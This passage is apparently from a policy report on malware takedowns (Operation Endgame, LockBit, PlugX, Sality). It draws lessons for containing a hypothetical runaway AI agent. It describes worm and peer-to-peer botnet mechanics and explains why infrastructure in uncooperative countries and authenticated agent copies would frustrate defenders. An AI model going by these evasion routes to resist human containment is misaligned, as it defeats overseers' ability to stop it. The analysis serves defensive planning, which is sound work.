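Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) says the agency has supported the operation since 2022. The first round therefore took roughly two years to prepare, about as long as the Emotet takedown. The operation has had five main rounds so far.

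| Date of action | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Countries | Arrests announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27–29 May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee, TrickBot | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | 13 | 4 |
| 19–22 May 2025 | Successors and rebuilt versions of earlier malware | About 300 | 650 | 7 | None, but 20 arrest warrants |
| 10–13 November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 | 11 | 1 |
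| 15–19 June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | 142 | 8 | None |
| Early November 2026, announced on the 12th | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 | 9 | None |

CyberScoop reported that the one arrest in the November 2025 round took place in Greece a week before the main action. Counts of the participating countries vary by source. For June 2026, Eurojust names eight, but Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* leaves out Belgium and France. For November 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) lists nine: Bulgaria, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Moldova, the Netherlands, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

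Server counts are a poor measure of how much harm each round prevented, because a single main server can matter more than a hundred relays, as it did with Emotet. The figures for stolen data are also easy to misread. Otto writes that the 6.4 million credentials from November 2026 belonged to 6.4 million victims, but Knauth (2026), citing the German authorities, reports in *Schlag gegen Internetkriminelle* that the credentials came from just over 40,000 victims.

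The time between rounds fell from twelve months to between five and seven. Prosecutors and police know each other by now, and a seized server often contains leads for the next case. Between the first two rounds, for example, police found customers of the SmokeLoader botnet in a database they had seized. They searched homes, made arrests and visited some customers for a talk. They also took offline several cryptocurrency exchanges that had handled criminal money.

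The criminals have recovered about as quickly. By the operation's own account, the May 2025 round targeted new variants and successor groups that had appeared after the first round. Both rounds targeted TrickBot, which had brought Emotet back.

Few of the suspects have been caught. According to Knauth, authorities have issued 47 arrest warrants since 2024, disabled 17 kinds of malware, and secured or frozen more than 270 million euros. The five rounds in the table led to only five announced arrests, though follow-up actions added some. Many of the suspects probably live where the participating police cannot arrest them. SocGholish, one of the June 2026 targets, has links to Evil Corp, a Russian criminal group. The police also try to unsettle suspects through the operation's website, where they address criminals in Russian, announce a fourth "season", and ask which of the players is hiding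 the biggest secret.

Endgame has also cleaned many hacked websites. Criminals spread SocGholish through hacked sites that showed visitors a fake browser update. In June 2026 the authorities cleaned 14,971 of these sites, including those of restaurants and car repair shops, and the Dutch police removed the hidden access that the hackers had left. In November they and their partners cleaned another 681 sites that were spreading Gootloader. Cleaning a site on a server in a country that had not agreed raises the same legal problem as the Emotet operation. The cleaned sites were also a fairly small share of those at risk, because the login details of 1.4 million websites had leaked, and criminals could use them to infect sites again unless the owners changed their passwords.

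### Why police acted against StealC twice

StealC is an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other login data from a computer, and it can also install further malware. Other criminals pay to use it and have often delivered it with Amadey, a loader, so police and Microsoft acted against both in June 2026. They seized around 50 domains and nearly 200 active command servers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* (2026). The Dutch police (Politie) say in *Operation Endgame* that the seized servers held more than 24 million stolen logins from at least 384,000 computers.

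Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) gives the reason for the second action. Since June, the police have watched continuously for new StealC servers. By 12 November they and their partners had taken down 102 servers, of which the Dutch police took down 80. StealC was therefore included in the November round at least partly because of this monitoring. If all 102 servers date from after the June action, the authorities removed about five a week.

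There are two likely reasons why new servers kept appearing. First, the authorities announced no arrests in June or November, so the people who develop and rent out StealC may still be in business, and a customer who loses one server can rent another. Second, StealC seems to rely heavily on numeric internet addresses instead of domain names. Many of the servers from June used numeric addresses, and Operation Endgame's *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks* lists all 257 domains under Gootloader and CastleRAT. Without a domain name to take over, police cannot easily redirect the traffic to a sinkhole, so they have to find each server and get it shut down.

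A runaway AI agent would require something closer to constant removal than to a joint action every six months. Constant removal suits StealC partly because much of the work can be done in the Netherlands, where many of the servers presumably are. If the criminals moved to hosting companies in a country that ignores foreign requests, the Dutch police could still see new servers appear but could not remove them as easily.

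### Microsoft's use of AI in June 2026

In the June action, Microsoft's investigators analysed the malware with AI tools, including the company's assistant Copilot, by asking questions in plain English instead of working through the code by hand. According to Microsoft, tasks that normally took hours or days took minutes, and the tools helped the investigators find hidden data and test their findings.

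The analysis also changed the legal case. Separate criminals had developed StealC and Amadey, but the investigators found that both relied on the same infrastructure. Microsoft's lawyers could therefore treat them as parts of a single conspiracy under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, an American law against organised crime that also allows civil lawsuits. They brought one case against several people who had helped run the operation, and Microsoft disrupted both kinds of malware at the same time with a court's approval.

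Microsoft says it disrupted more than 200 command servers, identified over 18,000 victims' computers and cut the criminals' control of them. These were only some of the infected computers, since the company had linked the two programs to more than 140,000 in the first two weeks of May alone.

The time savings are Microsoft's own estimate for a product it sells, and Infosecurity Magazine gives no figures for how often the tools made mistakes. The claim is still plausible, because current AI models are good at reading unfamiliar code, which is slow work for people. Faster analysis would help against an agent that changes its methods while defenders study it. But in June, Microsoft still needed a court's authorisation before it could act, and the police forces still had to agree on a common week.

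## LockBit, 2024

LockBit is a criminal group that rents out ransomware to other criminals. In February 2024, police took over its servers in Operation Cronos and then used its website to make customers distrust the group. LockBit had new sites running within days, while Emotet had needed almost ten months to return. But LockBit has never regained its former share of ransomware attacks, probably more because of the people it lost than the servers.

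### How the business worked

LockBit appeared in September 2019 and was active on Russian crime forums by January 2020. A core team wrote the ransomware and ran the websites. Its customers, called affiliates, broke into companies' networks, copied their data and locked their files. Victims paid for a decryption tool and to keep their data off LockBit's leak site, a dark web page where the group published data stolen from those who refused.

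In most ransomware groups that use affiliates, the core team collects the ransom and passes 80 per cent to the affiliate. Affiliates who felt cheated have sometimes taken revenge. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, a study of LockBit's leaked records by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, reports that LockBit let affiliates collect the ransom and send the core team 20 per cent. The core team took little risk, because only it could release the decryption tool, and it did so only after receiving its share.

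Data from the group's servers, published in the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, show that affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024. They targeted over 100 hospitals and healthcare companies, and at least 2,110 victims negotiated to some degree. The Stack reported that American officials put the group's ransoms at over $500 million. However, at most 80 of the 194 affiliates the agency identified seem to have ever received a ransom.

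Police targeted the servers where LockBit affiliates prepared attacks and negotiated with victims. There was no botnet to redirect or clean, because ransomware does its damage quickly and needs no further contact with its makers.

### Twenty-two months of preparation

France asked Eurojust to open a case 22 months before the action, in April 2022. The British inquiry, which became the leading one, may have started earlier. It grew out of work by a regional police unit in south-west England.

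Eurojust hosted five coordination meetings (Eurojust, 2024). Europol organised 27 operational meetings and four "sprints", week-long sessions in which investigators worked through technical leads together. It also traced cryptocurrency payments and sent three experts to the command post in London for the action.

The ten countries in the investigation were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Counting Finland, where some of the servers were, and Poland and Ukraine, where the arrests took place, at least 13 countries played some part.

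Several of LockBit's sites began showing error messages at about 8 p.m. GMT on 19 February 2024, according to *Unveiling the Fallout* by Trend Micro, a security company that followed the operation. An hour later, the sites came back with a notice that the National Crime Agency now controlled them. Police in Poland and Ukraine each arrested a suspect the next morning.

The authorities took down 34 servers in eight countries and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. They also closed about 14,000 accounts that Riehle (2024), in *LockBit Ransomware Disrupted*, describes only as "rogue". The National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* adds that the task force seized the servers behind Stealbit, the tool that affiliates used to copy victims' data. The agency also obtained LockBit's source code and over 1,000 decryption keys, a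 total that rose to more than 2,500 by May. Japanese police, the FBI and the agency developed free tools to help victims recover their files.

The agency has not explained how it got in. LockBit's leader, who called himself LockBitSupp, blamed a flaw in PHP, a common programming language for websites. Other criminals pointed out that the flaw was more than six months old and asked why he had not fixed it.

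### Turning the affiliates against the group

Police kept the design of LockBit's seized website, including the countdown clocks the group had used to threaten victims, instead of replacing the site with a notice as they usually do. They filled it with news of arrests, indictments and decryption keys. According to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos*, the agency posted new material every day for a week and then took the site down. Affiliates who logged in to their control panel found a personal message telling them that police had taken over and might contact them.

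The head of the agency said the operation had damaged LockBit's capability and, "most notably, the credibility" of the group. Credibility matters in this business because criminals who have never met cannot enforce their agreements in court. Affiliates have to trust the core team to protect their identities and to release the decryption tool when a victim pays. Victims also have to believe that paying will get their files back and keep their data private.

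The police published evidence against most of these beliefs. The servers still held data from victims who had paid, and the decryption tool had sometimes failed. The agency also found that LockBitSupp had lied about an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022. He had apologised publicly and claimed to have expelled the affiliate responsible, but the affiliate stayed and went on to build 127 attacks.

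Police also hinted that LockBitSupp had been talking to them. Less than an hour later, criminals on the messaging service Telegram were passing on "chatter that Lockbit is a snitch". Affiliates could not easily check whether the hint was true, so the safest response was to work with someone else. The suspicion also reached other groups. An operator of the Snatch ransomware warned on Telegram that they were all at risk, and rivals wanted to know how the police had got in.

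In Analyst1's *The Psychology Behind “Trolling” Ransomware Gangs*, a former FBI profiler who used to advise police on how to sow distrust among hackers explains the method. The profiler also studied how hackers react when mocked by people they believe are peers. LockBitSupp was a good target for this. He gave interviews, once paid people $1,000 to get a LockBit tattoo, and had offered $10 million to anyone who could discover his name.

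The campaign had weak moments too. The police had promised to reveal who LockBitSupp was, but they gave few details when the countdown ended, and some criminals concluded that they had been bluffing. LockBitSupp won some admiration by responding to the threat with a $20 million reward for anyone who could identify him, double his earlier offer.

### What LockBit did next

LockBitSupp put up new sites on 24 February, five days after the seizure, and listed the FBI's web address as the first victim. He told affiliates that he still had the group's data. Police had apparently missed some of the backups, whereas in the Emotet case they believed they had taken them all.

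Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* describes the second phase, which began on 5 May, when police brought the seized sites back online with new countdowns. Two days later they identified LockBitSupp, who had once offered $10 million to anyone who could name him, as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national. The United Kingdom, the United States and Australia sanctioned him, and American prosecutors unsealed an indictment. The American government offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

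Twelve countries took part in the third phase, announced on 1 October 2024, and police made four arrests. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* reports that one of those arrested was a suspected LockBit developer, detained on holiday at France's request. British police arrested two people for supporting an affiliate. Spanish police seized nine servers and arrested an administrator of a "bulletproof" hosting service, which ignores complaints about its customers. According to Albanian Daily News' *LockBit Power Cut*, Europol had organised another seven sprints since the start of the year, three of them devoted entirely to tracing cryptocurrency.

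LockBit announced version 4.0 of its software that December. Anyone who paid $777 could join, and the advertisement promised recruits a Lamborghini. The incident response company Arete saw no cases involving this version in 2025. Unknown hackers broke into the affiliates' control panel and published its database with the message "Don't do crime" on 7 May 2025, exactly a year after the police had named Khoroshev.

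Version 5.0 followed in September 2025 and was more successful. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counts 163 victims on LockBit's leak site in the first three months of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. LockBit ranked fourth, with about 8 per cent of all listed victims, compared with 20 to 30 per cent before the takedown. Check Point warns that some listings may be old or invented.

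After its recovery, LockBit listed fewer victims each quarter and dropped out of the top ten, according to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026). Researchers quoted there suggest that former affiliates had found new partners and did not want to return. The group still exists, and the tracking site ransomware.live recorded a new listing on 19 October 2026.

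### How much of the fall police can take credit for

The National Crime Agency reported in May 2024 that average monthly LockBit attacks in the United Kingdom had fallen by 73 per cent since February, and that the number of active affiliates had fallen to 69. The usual comparison with 194 exaggerates the drop, because 194 counts every affiliate the agency had identified up to February 2024, and some had probably already stopped. The agency was also assessing its own operation, so outside measurements are more useful.

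Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 35% as Victims Resist Demands* reports a finding by Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, that payments to LockBit fell by about 79 per cent between the first and second halves of 2024. The first half already included four months after the takedown, so the fall from LockBit's earlier income may have been larger.

Gray and colleagues used the database that hackers published in May 2025, which covers 132 days from December 2024 to April 2025. They checked it against blockchain records, crime forums and LockBit's leak site, and found that 11.5 per cent of compromises led to a payment, compared with 54 per cent before the operation.

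The study probably compares a success rate per attack with a success rate per affiliate. The figure of 11.5 per cent matches 18 ransom payments divided by 156 copies of the ransomware built to attack companies. The earlier figure of 54 per cent, which the study takes from National Crime Agency disclosures, matches 80 affiliates who apparently received money divided by 148 who built attacks. In the leaked database, 54 affiliates built attacks but there were only 18 payments, so at most a third of them can have earned anything. This is still clearly worse than 54 per cent, but those affiliates had four months to succeed, while the earlier group had up to twenty.

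Other factors could also have hurt LockBit. Two leading crime forums, Exploit and XSS, had banned LockBitSupp shortly before the operation, which made it harder for him to reassure affiliates. The share of all ransomware victims who paid also fell, from 72.2 per cent in 2023 to 63.8 per cent in 2024 and 28.8 per cent in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The small drop in 2024 cannot explain why LockBit lost 79 per cent of its income within that year, but the 2025 drop probably explains part of the low success rate in the leaked database.

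Other groups kept growing while LockBit shrank, which also suggests that the causes were specific to LockBit. Operation Cronos, including the sanctions in May, therefore probably caused most of the fall in LockBit's income in 2024. The sanctions made it legally risky for many victims to pay Khoroshev's group, whatever affiliates thought of him.

The operation had much less effect on ransomware as a whole. *Worldwide Ransomware, 2024* (2025), by the American intelligence office CTIIC, counts 5,289 attacks worldwide in 2024, 15 per cent more than in 2023, when attacks had risen by 77 per cent. The office credits police with the slowdown. It may be right, but nobody knows whether attacks would have kept growing at the 2023 rate without the police. The count also relies on claims by criminals, which the office says are often inflated.

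Affiliates could move to another group when police disrupted theirs. LockBit had gained from this in December 2023. After police disrupted a rival group, ALPHV, LockBitSupp advertised for ALPHV's members, and 20 affiliates joined LockBit. After February 2024, criminals left LockBit for groups such as Akira and Play. The founder of The Gentlemen, one of the two largest groups in late 2026, had also once worked with LockBit. In the third quarter of 2026, ransomware groups listed 2,830 victims, the most on record, and 117 groups claimed at least one.

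Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, propose judging an operation's effect on the group separately from its effect on the wider criminal market. By that standard, Operation Cronos did well against LockBit but had rather little effect on the market.

### The suspects in Russia

American prosecutors have charged Khoroshev and two alleged affiliates, Ivan Kondratyev and Artur Sungatov, all Russian nationals. Russia has not handed over any of them. Its constitution forbids extraditing its own citizens, so it could refuse without relying on the grounds that the Budapest Convention gives its members. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future told Duo a month after the operation that police were never going to shut LockBit down completely "without help from Russia".

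Russia could prosecute the men, but it may see little reason to. CTIIC found no claimed ransomware attacks in Russia in 2024, which fits the common view that Russian authorities tolerate hackers who leave Russian targets alone. Criminals on the forums speculated that LockBitSupp worked with the FSB, Russia's security service, but Trend Micro could not confirm this.

Suspects can still be caught if they travel, as the alleged developer was. *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (The Moscow Times, September 2026) describes three extraditions in unrelated cases. Such cases remain relatively rare, according to Eckel's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*, about a former FSB employee who was apparently careless enough to be caught abroad. Khoroshev can avoid this risk by staying at home. Sanctions and a travel ban limit his life and business but do not stop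 him from running a server.

### What would work without anyone to frighten

Against a runaway AI agent, many of the measures that police used on LockBit would have nobody to act on.

| Measure | Effect on LockBit | Does it depend on frightening people? |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing servers | Main sites out of its control for five days | No |
| Freezing cryptocurrency accounts | Less money to spend | No, if the system has to pay for its servers |
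| Recovering decryption keys | Some victims could restore files without paying | No |
| Exposing affiliates and mocking the leader | Affiliates left or worked with other groups | Yes |
| Naming and sanctioning the leader | Riskier for others to pay him or work with him | Mostly |
| Arresting suspects | A few people removed, and a warning to others | Partly |

The server seizures, which did not rely on fear, had the shortest effect because LockBitSupp could rent new servers. The loss of affiliates lasted much longer because he could not regain the trust of experienced hackers. Unlike affiliates, copies of an agent would not leave because of a rumour or fear of arrest on holiday. Defenders who seized a server that the copies used to communicate might be able to send them false messages, depending on how well the copies checked where messages came from.

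LockBit may also have moved some attacks to other countries for fear of the police. Over half of its victims used to be American, but in early 2026 only 21 per cent were, while the shares in Italy, Brazil and Turkey had grown. Check Point Research suspects that LockBit was avoiding countries that pursue it, though the group may also have recruited affiliates with different targets. An autonomous agent that favoured countries with weak enforcement would have to identify them itself.

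The threat of prison could still deter some people who supply a runaway agent, such as those who rent it servers without vetting their customers or sell it stolen passwords. The closest precedent is probably the arrest in Spain of the administrator whose service hosted LockBit. Police could make a similar arrest without knowing who, if anyone, controlled the agent.

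## PlugX, a worm its operators had abandoned

PlugX is malware that hackers linked to China have used for years. One version spreads between computers on USB drives, and it kept spreading after its operators abandoned the server that controlled it. That makes it the closest existing case to a runaway AI agent, though it could do far less. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia took over the server's address for $7, and later worked out how to delete the malware from any infected computer that was online. Sekoia let each government decide whether to use this method on its own territory, and ten countries did.

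### How the worm spread

PlugX lets someone run commands on another person's computer and copy its files. It dates from 2008, and several hacking groups have shared it. According to Sekoia's April 2024 findings, quoted in The Hacker News (2024), most of these groups have been attributed to front companies linked to China's Ministry of State Security. In 2020, a group researchers call Mustang Panda released the version that copies itself to USB drives. According to SecurityWeek, the group was probably trying to steal data from networks with no internet connection. The American government says China paid for this version. Courthouse News' *DOJ discloses operation that wiped China-backed malware from thousands of US computers* (2025) reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman denied any involvement.

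On an infected USB drive, PlugX moves the owner's files into a hidden folder and leaves a shortcut with the drive's name. Clicking the shortcut opens a window showing the files, so nothing seems wrong. The click also starts a legitimate program that loads a malicious file stored beside it, and this file unpacks PlugX. The malware then copies itself to the computer, sets itself to start with Windows, and checks every 30 seconds for another USB drive to infect. It also copies some of the computer's files to a hidden folder on the drive, presumably to get them out of an offline network when someone carries the drive elsewhere.

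None of these steps needs a command server. *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* (Szappanos, 2023) describes outbreaks in Papua New Guinea in August 2022 and in Ghana, 10,000 miles away, the following January. Infections also appeared in Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

Infected computers with an internet connection contacted a server for commands, at an IP address written into the malware. Sekoia thinks the operators probably abandoned this server because the worm had spread too widely for them to manage all the machines. They may not have abandoned their other servers, though. The slides for the conference talk *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) list four known command servers for the worm's different variants, with the status of the other three as an open question.

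### What Sekoia found at the address

Félix Aimé and Charles Meslay, the two Sekoia researchers, tested the address at 10:32 on 21 September 2023 and got no reply. They then acquired it, apparently within the hour, and it began receiving about 1,000 requests per second. They needed no court order or help from a foreign government, because nobody was using the address.

PlugX encrypts its messages with a key that is partly in the malware and partly supplied by the server, and it does not check who runs the server. A criminal could therefore have paid the same $7 and sent the infected computers any command.

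Over six months, Sekoia saw more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries, with between 90,000 and 100,000 on a typical day. In a one-day count, about 15 countries had over 80 per cent of the infections. The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries* names Nigeria, India, Iran, Indonesia and the United States among the countries with the most infections, and TechRadar's *Millions of devices still connect to this dangerous malware* adds China and the United Kingdom.

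These are counts of addresses, and nobody knows how many computers were behind them because PlugX does not give each victim an identifier. Many computers in an office can share one address, while a home computer may get a new address every few days. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) had the same problem with Conficker, an earlier worm. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, they warn that address counts can be wrong by a factor of ten within days, and that new addresses are unlikely to be new infections if the daily total stays level.

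SecurityWeek reports an average of 20,000 new PlugX infections per day, but many of these were probably old infections with new addresses. At that rate, the daily total should have grown quickly unless owners were cleaning or switching off almost as many machines, yet it stayed near 100,000. Sekoia later spoke of several million victims worldwide, which is possible if that figure includes everyone since 2020, but Aimé and Meslay call PlugX "essentially a small botnet" in their own slides.

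### Two ways to delete it

The developers of PlugX had built in a command that makes it delete itself. Aimé and Meslay found that their server could trigger this command on every infected computer by sending each one the same single reply. The command did not clean infected USB drives, however, so an owner could reinfect a computer by opening an old drive.

The second method used six replies to make PlugX save and run a small removal program. The program cleaned the computer and any infected drive plugged in at the time, and put the owner's files back in their usual place. The researchers considered this method very intrusive because it rearranged folders and deleted the data that PlugX had collected on the drive. Investigators might have wanted that data, since it could show what the hackers were looking for.

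Both methods depended on PlugX obeying whoever held the address. Defenders could not count on this with a runaway AI agent.

Sekoia could have sent the self-delete command to every computer that connected. There was a good case for doing so, since the command removed only the malware and most owners probably did not know their computers were infected. Waiting was also risky, because someone able to intercept the traffic could have taken control of the machines even while Sekoia held the address.

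But this would have changed computers in more than 170 countries without asking any of their governments. Police had already met legal objections when they did something similar to Emotet, and Sekoia was a private company with no police powers. In many countries, its staff could have committed a crime by altering data on other people's computers without permission, even if they meant well.

So the company offered the choice to national authorities, an arrangement Aimé and Meslay call "sovereign disinfection". It contacted police and computer emergency response teams in the affected countries and gave them data from the sinkhole. It also made the offer public in April 2024.

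### Cleaning with each country's consent

A country that agreed had to send Sekoia a list of the networks it wanted cleaned, such as those of its internet providers. Naming the country was not enough because, as The Record explains, a computer in one country may connect to the internet through another, for example by satellite. For the next three months, the server would remove the malware whenever PlugX contacted it from a listed network. The list made Sekoia less likely to clean a computer in the wrong country, but this could still happen because a computer abroad that sent its traffic through a listed network would look local.

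The Paris prosecutor's office began the operation on 18 July 2024, nearly ten months after the takeover. It worked with the French gendarmerie, which by then controlled the server, and Europol passed the removal method to other countries, according to Security Affairs. The first clean-ups helped about a hundred victims in France, Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that Sekoia built the system in one week. Officials could log in, see the infections in their country, and choose which networks or address ranges to clean. The campaign mainly used the self-delete command because it was simpler and less intrusive. Building the tools therefore took little of the ten months. Some of that time went to studying the worm, and much of the rest probably went to finding a lawful way to act.

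Most countries never took part:

| Stage | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| Sekoia saw infections | More than 170 |
| Asked for the data on infected networks | 34 |
| Showed interest in remote removal | 22 |
| Carried it out | 10 |

A government could stay out by not replying. Some of the 24 countries that took the data but did not use remote removal may have preferred to warn the owners themselves. That is a weaker explanation for the drop from 22 to ten. Infosecurity Magazine describes the campaign as technically straightforward but legally complex, so some governments may have wanted to act but found no legal basis for it.

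By late December 2024, the server had sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses, an average of almost eleven per address, perhaps because several computers shared an address or because infected drives kept bringing the worm back. Sekoia was not surprised by the small number of addresses. In its updated report of 26 December, quoted by The Hacker News, it explained that the countries asking for removal "were not the most infected ones" and that some had listed only particular networks or addresses.

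The campaign's total of 5,539 is less than 6 per cent of the roughly 100,000 addresses that Sekoia saw on a single day. Even that percentage overstates the campaign's coverage, because the total built up over several months. The operation could technically reach every infected computer that was online, but legally it covered only a small part of them.

### The FBI's nine warrants

The United States was one of the most infected countries, and it used the French-held server to clean infected computers within its borders. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, an FBI agent explains that the server first used a command built into PlugX to get each infected computer's address. If the address was American, the server sent the self-delete command. PlugX then removed its files and the settings that made it start with Windows, stopped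 running, and deleted what was left of itself. The FBI had tested the command beforehand and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions.

The FBI acted under the 2016 American rule on remote searches. A court in Pennsylvania issued the first warrant on 28 August 2024. Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI had to apply repeatedly and obtained nine in total.

The affidavit also included a request to delay telling the owners until January, on the grounds that publicity might prompt the hackers to change the malware. This argument was fairly weak by then, because Sekoia had described the removal methods publicly in April and French prosecutors had announced their operation in July.

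The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. Later that month, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* announced that the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, though, as elsewhere, the number of computers was probably much lower. The FBI did not clean every infected computer. In December 2024, it had told the judge that it was still cleaning machines at a steady rate and that many were still infected.

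The United States may be one of the ten countries in Sekoia's total, so adding the American total to it could double-count. Even if the two totals do not overlap, they come to fewer than 10,000.

The American operation shows that a country can consent quickly. The FBI had its first warrant within six weeks of the start of the French campaign, and France did not have to break American law or send officers abroad. But this was an easy case between two friendly governments, and it depended on American authorities who wanted the malware gone, a rule that covered the whole country, and a judge willing to approve the same request nine times.

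### What stayed infected

Even with a government's consent, Sekoia could not clean a computer that never connected to the internet. Mustang Panda was probably after such computers, so some of the most sensitive infections may have been out of reach from the start. Aimé and Meslay concluded that spreading through USB drives made the worm "nearly unstoppable". The removal program could clean a drive only if it was plugged in when the program ran, and an infected drive left in a drawer could infect a computer years later.

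The larger group of machines was online, in countries that had not asked for removal. Sekoia could see them contacting its server every day and had a command that would have removed the worm. These countries were not necessarily hostile. China, whose government was accused of paying for the worm, was among the most infected countries and so apparently had many computers to clean.

Controlling the address kept anyone else from using it to command the infected machines, but those machines could still infect more USB drives. Removing the operator nearly solves the problem when a botnet spreads only through emails the operator sends. A worm that copies itself keeps spreading without an operator, and an AI agent that copies itself might too. Ten months of preparation was tolerable only because PlugX did little besides spread when it received no commands.

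Defenders can still warn owners without changing anything on their computers. The Shadowserver Foundation, working with Sekoia, offers organisations details of the PlugX infections on their networks, according to Senki's *PlugX Infections*. This avoids the problem of consent but relies on owners to act.

Conficker, the main precedent, is discouraging on this point. The worm began infecting Windows computers in November 2008 and reached more than five million. Every day it generated a list of 250 domain names, and its unknown author could send it new instructions by registering one of them. Microsoft, security researchers and the companies that manage domain names formed a voluntary coalition, the Conficker Working Group, to register or block the names first. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history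 funded by the American government, says the group then had less than three weeks to coordinate with over 100 countries. Most national registries cooperated, and China had quickly agreed to block names for an earlier version. A few said their rules forbade it. Some wanted a court order first, and Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, points out that even one day's delay could hinder the response, because the list changed daily. The group kept the author out of most of the botnet, despite missing two names in March 2009. But it could not easily have used its sinkholes to clean the machines, as Sekoia did, because Conficker accepted only code signed with its author's secret key. About seven million computers were still infected that October. Six years after the worm appeared, when its author had long since abandoned it, Asghari and colleagues still found nearly a million infected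 computers. They also found that the national centres several countries had set up to help owners clean their computers had made no visible difference.

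## Sality, a botnet with no central server

Machines in the Sality botnet passed the operator's instructions to each other, so defenders had no single address to take over, unlike with PlugX. On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike and the authorities of four countries cut the machines off from one another and from the operator. The action also isolated machines in countries that took no part, but it left the malware on every infected machine.

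### How it survived for 23 years

Sality appeared in June 2003 as a virus, a program that attaches itself to other programs. *Sality* (Falliere, 2011) traces the name to Salavat, the Russian town its creator may have come from. Whenever someone opened an infected program, Sality also ran and infected other programs on the computer, on USB drives and in shared network folders. The original program still worked, so the owner had little reason to suspect anything. Sality also shut down antivirus software. Unlike Emotet's operators, Sality's operator did not need to send emails to infect people, because victims spread the virus by copying files.

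Before 2008, each copy of Sality downloaded other malware from web addresses fixed in its code. If defenders blocked those addresses, newly infected machines were useless to the operator. The author solved this around 2008 by adding a peer-to-peer network.

From then on, every infected file carried a list of up to 1,000 super peers, which were infected machines that others could contact directly over the internet. Most infected machines sat behind a firewall or home router that blocked incoming connections, but they could still contact super peers. Every 40 minutes, each machine went through its list and compared its latest instructions with those of each super peer, and whichever had the older instructions received the newer ones. The operator could therefore spread new instructions by giving them to a few machines.

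As with Conficker, infected machines ignored instructions without the operator's digital signature, so defenders could not forge commands. Police could not easily seize all the super peers either. Falliere saw between 8,000 and 10,000 of them active at any one time in the first half of 2011.

Sality also attracted little attention. Its instructions listed where machines should download other malware, which sent spam, stole passwords or attacked other computers. For about the last eight years, this was mainly EggJagger, which replaces cryptocurrency addresses that the user copies with the operator's own. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* cites CrowdStrike's estimate that the operator stole at least $150,000 this way. That is less than $20,000 a year if the estimate is close, although other malware may have brought in more. This income could support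 one criminal with hardly any costs, but it was small compared with LockBit's ransoms, and police had more urgent cases.

### Counting the machines

Reports of the takedown measure the botnet's size in three different ways. Just before the action, more than 15,000 machines were receiving malware through the network, according to CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades*. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026), citing Europol, reports that the botnet gave its operator access to up to a million machines at its peak, and that investigators linked more than 11 million internet addresses to it over its lifetime.

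CyberScoop's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* reports the largest figure, a count of addresses, as 11 million infected devices. Address counts are no better a guide to the number of computers here than they were for PlugX.

The smallest figure may be too low. Smith writes in *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup* that CrowdStrike's report listed more than 33,000 machines when he consulted it on 4 September. Defenders may have kept finding infections as machines contacted their servers.

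The peak is also uncertain. *SoK*, a study of eleven peer-to-peer botnets by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, counted about a million Sality addresses on one day in November 2012. In the conference talk *Sality*, Kleissner (2015) reported more than two million infections a day.

Even so, Sality had probably lost more than 90 per cent of its machines before anyone isolated the rest. Owners replacing old Windows computers may have done more to shrink it than police did. The 2026 action therefore shows that defenders can isolate a peer-to-peer network of tens of thousands of machines, but it is weaker evidence that they could isolate a growing network of a million.

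### Replacing the peers

Rossow and colleagues identified two weaknesses common to peer-to-peer botnets. The machines must contact each other to spread instructions, and they cannot securely verify each other's identities, because that would require a central authority, which the design is meant to avoid. Defenders who add sinkholes to the machines' lists succeed completely when every active machine has at least one sinkhole on its list and can reach only sinkholes.

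Sality had some protection against this. Each machine scored every super peer on its list, raising the score for each correct reply and lowering it for a missing or malformed one. It passed on only addresses with positive scores, and replaced an old address with a new one only if the old one's score was negative. Defenders therefore could not simply flood the lists with invented addresses. Falliere thought that no single rogue machine could seriously harm the network, but suggested that a group of rogue super peers might.

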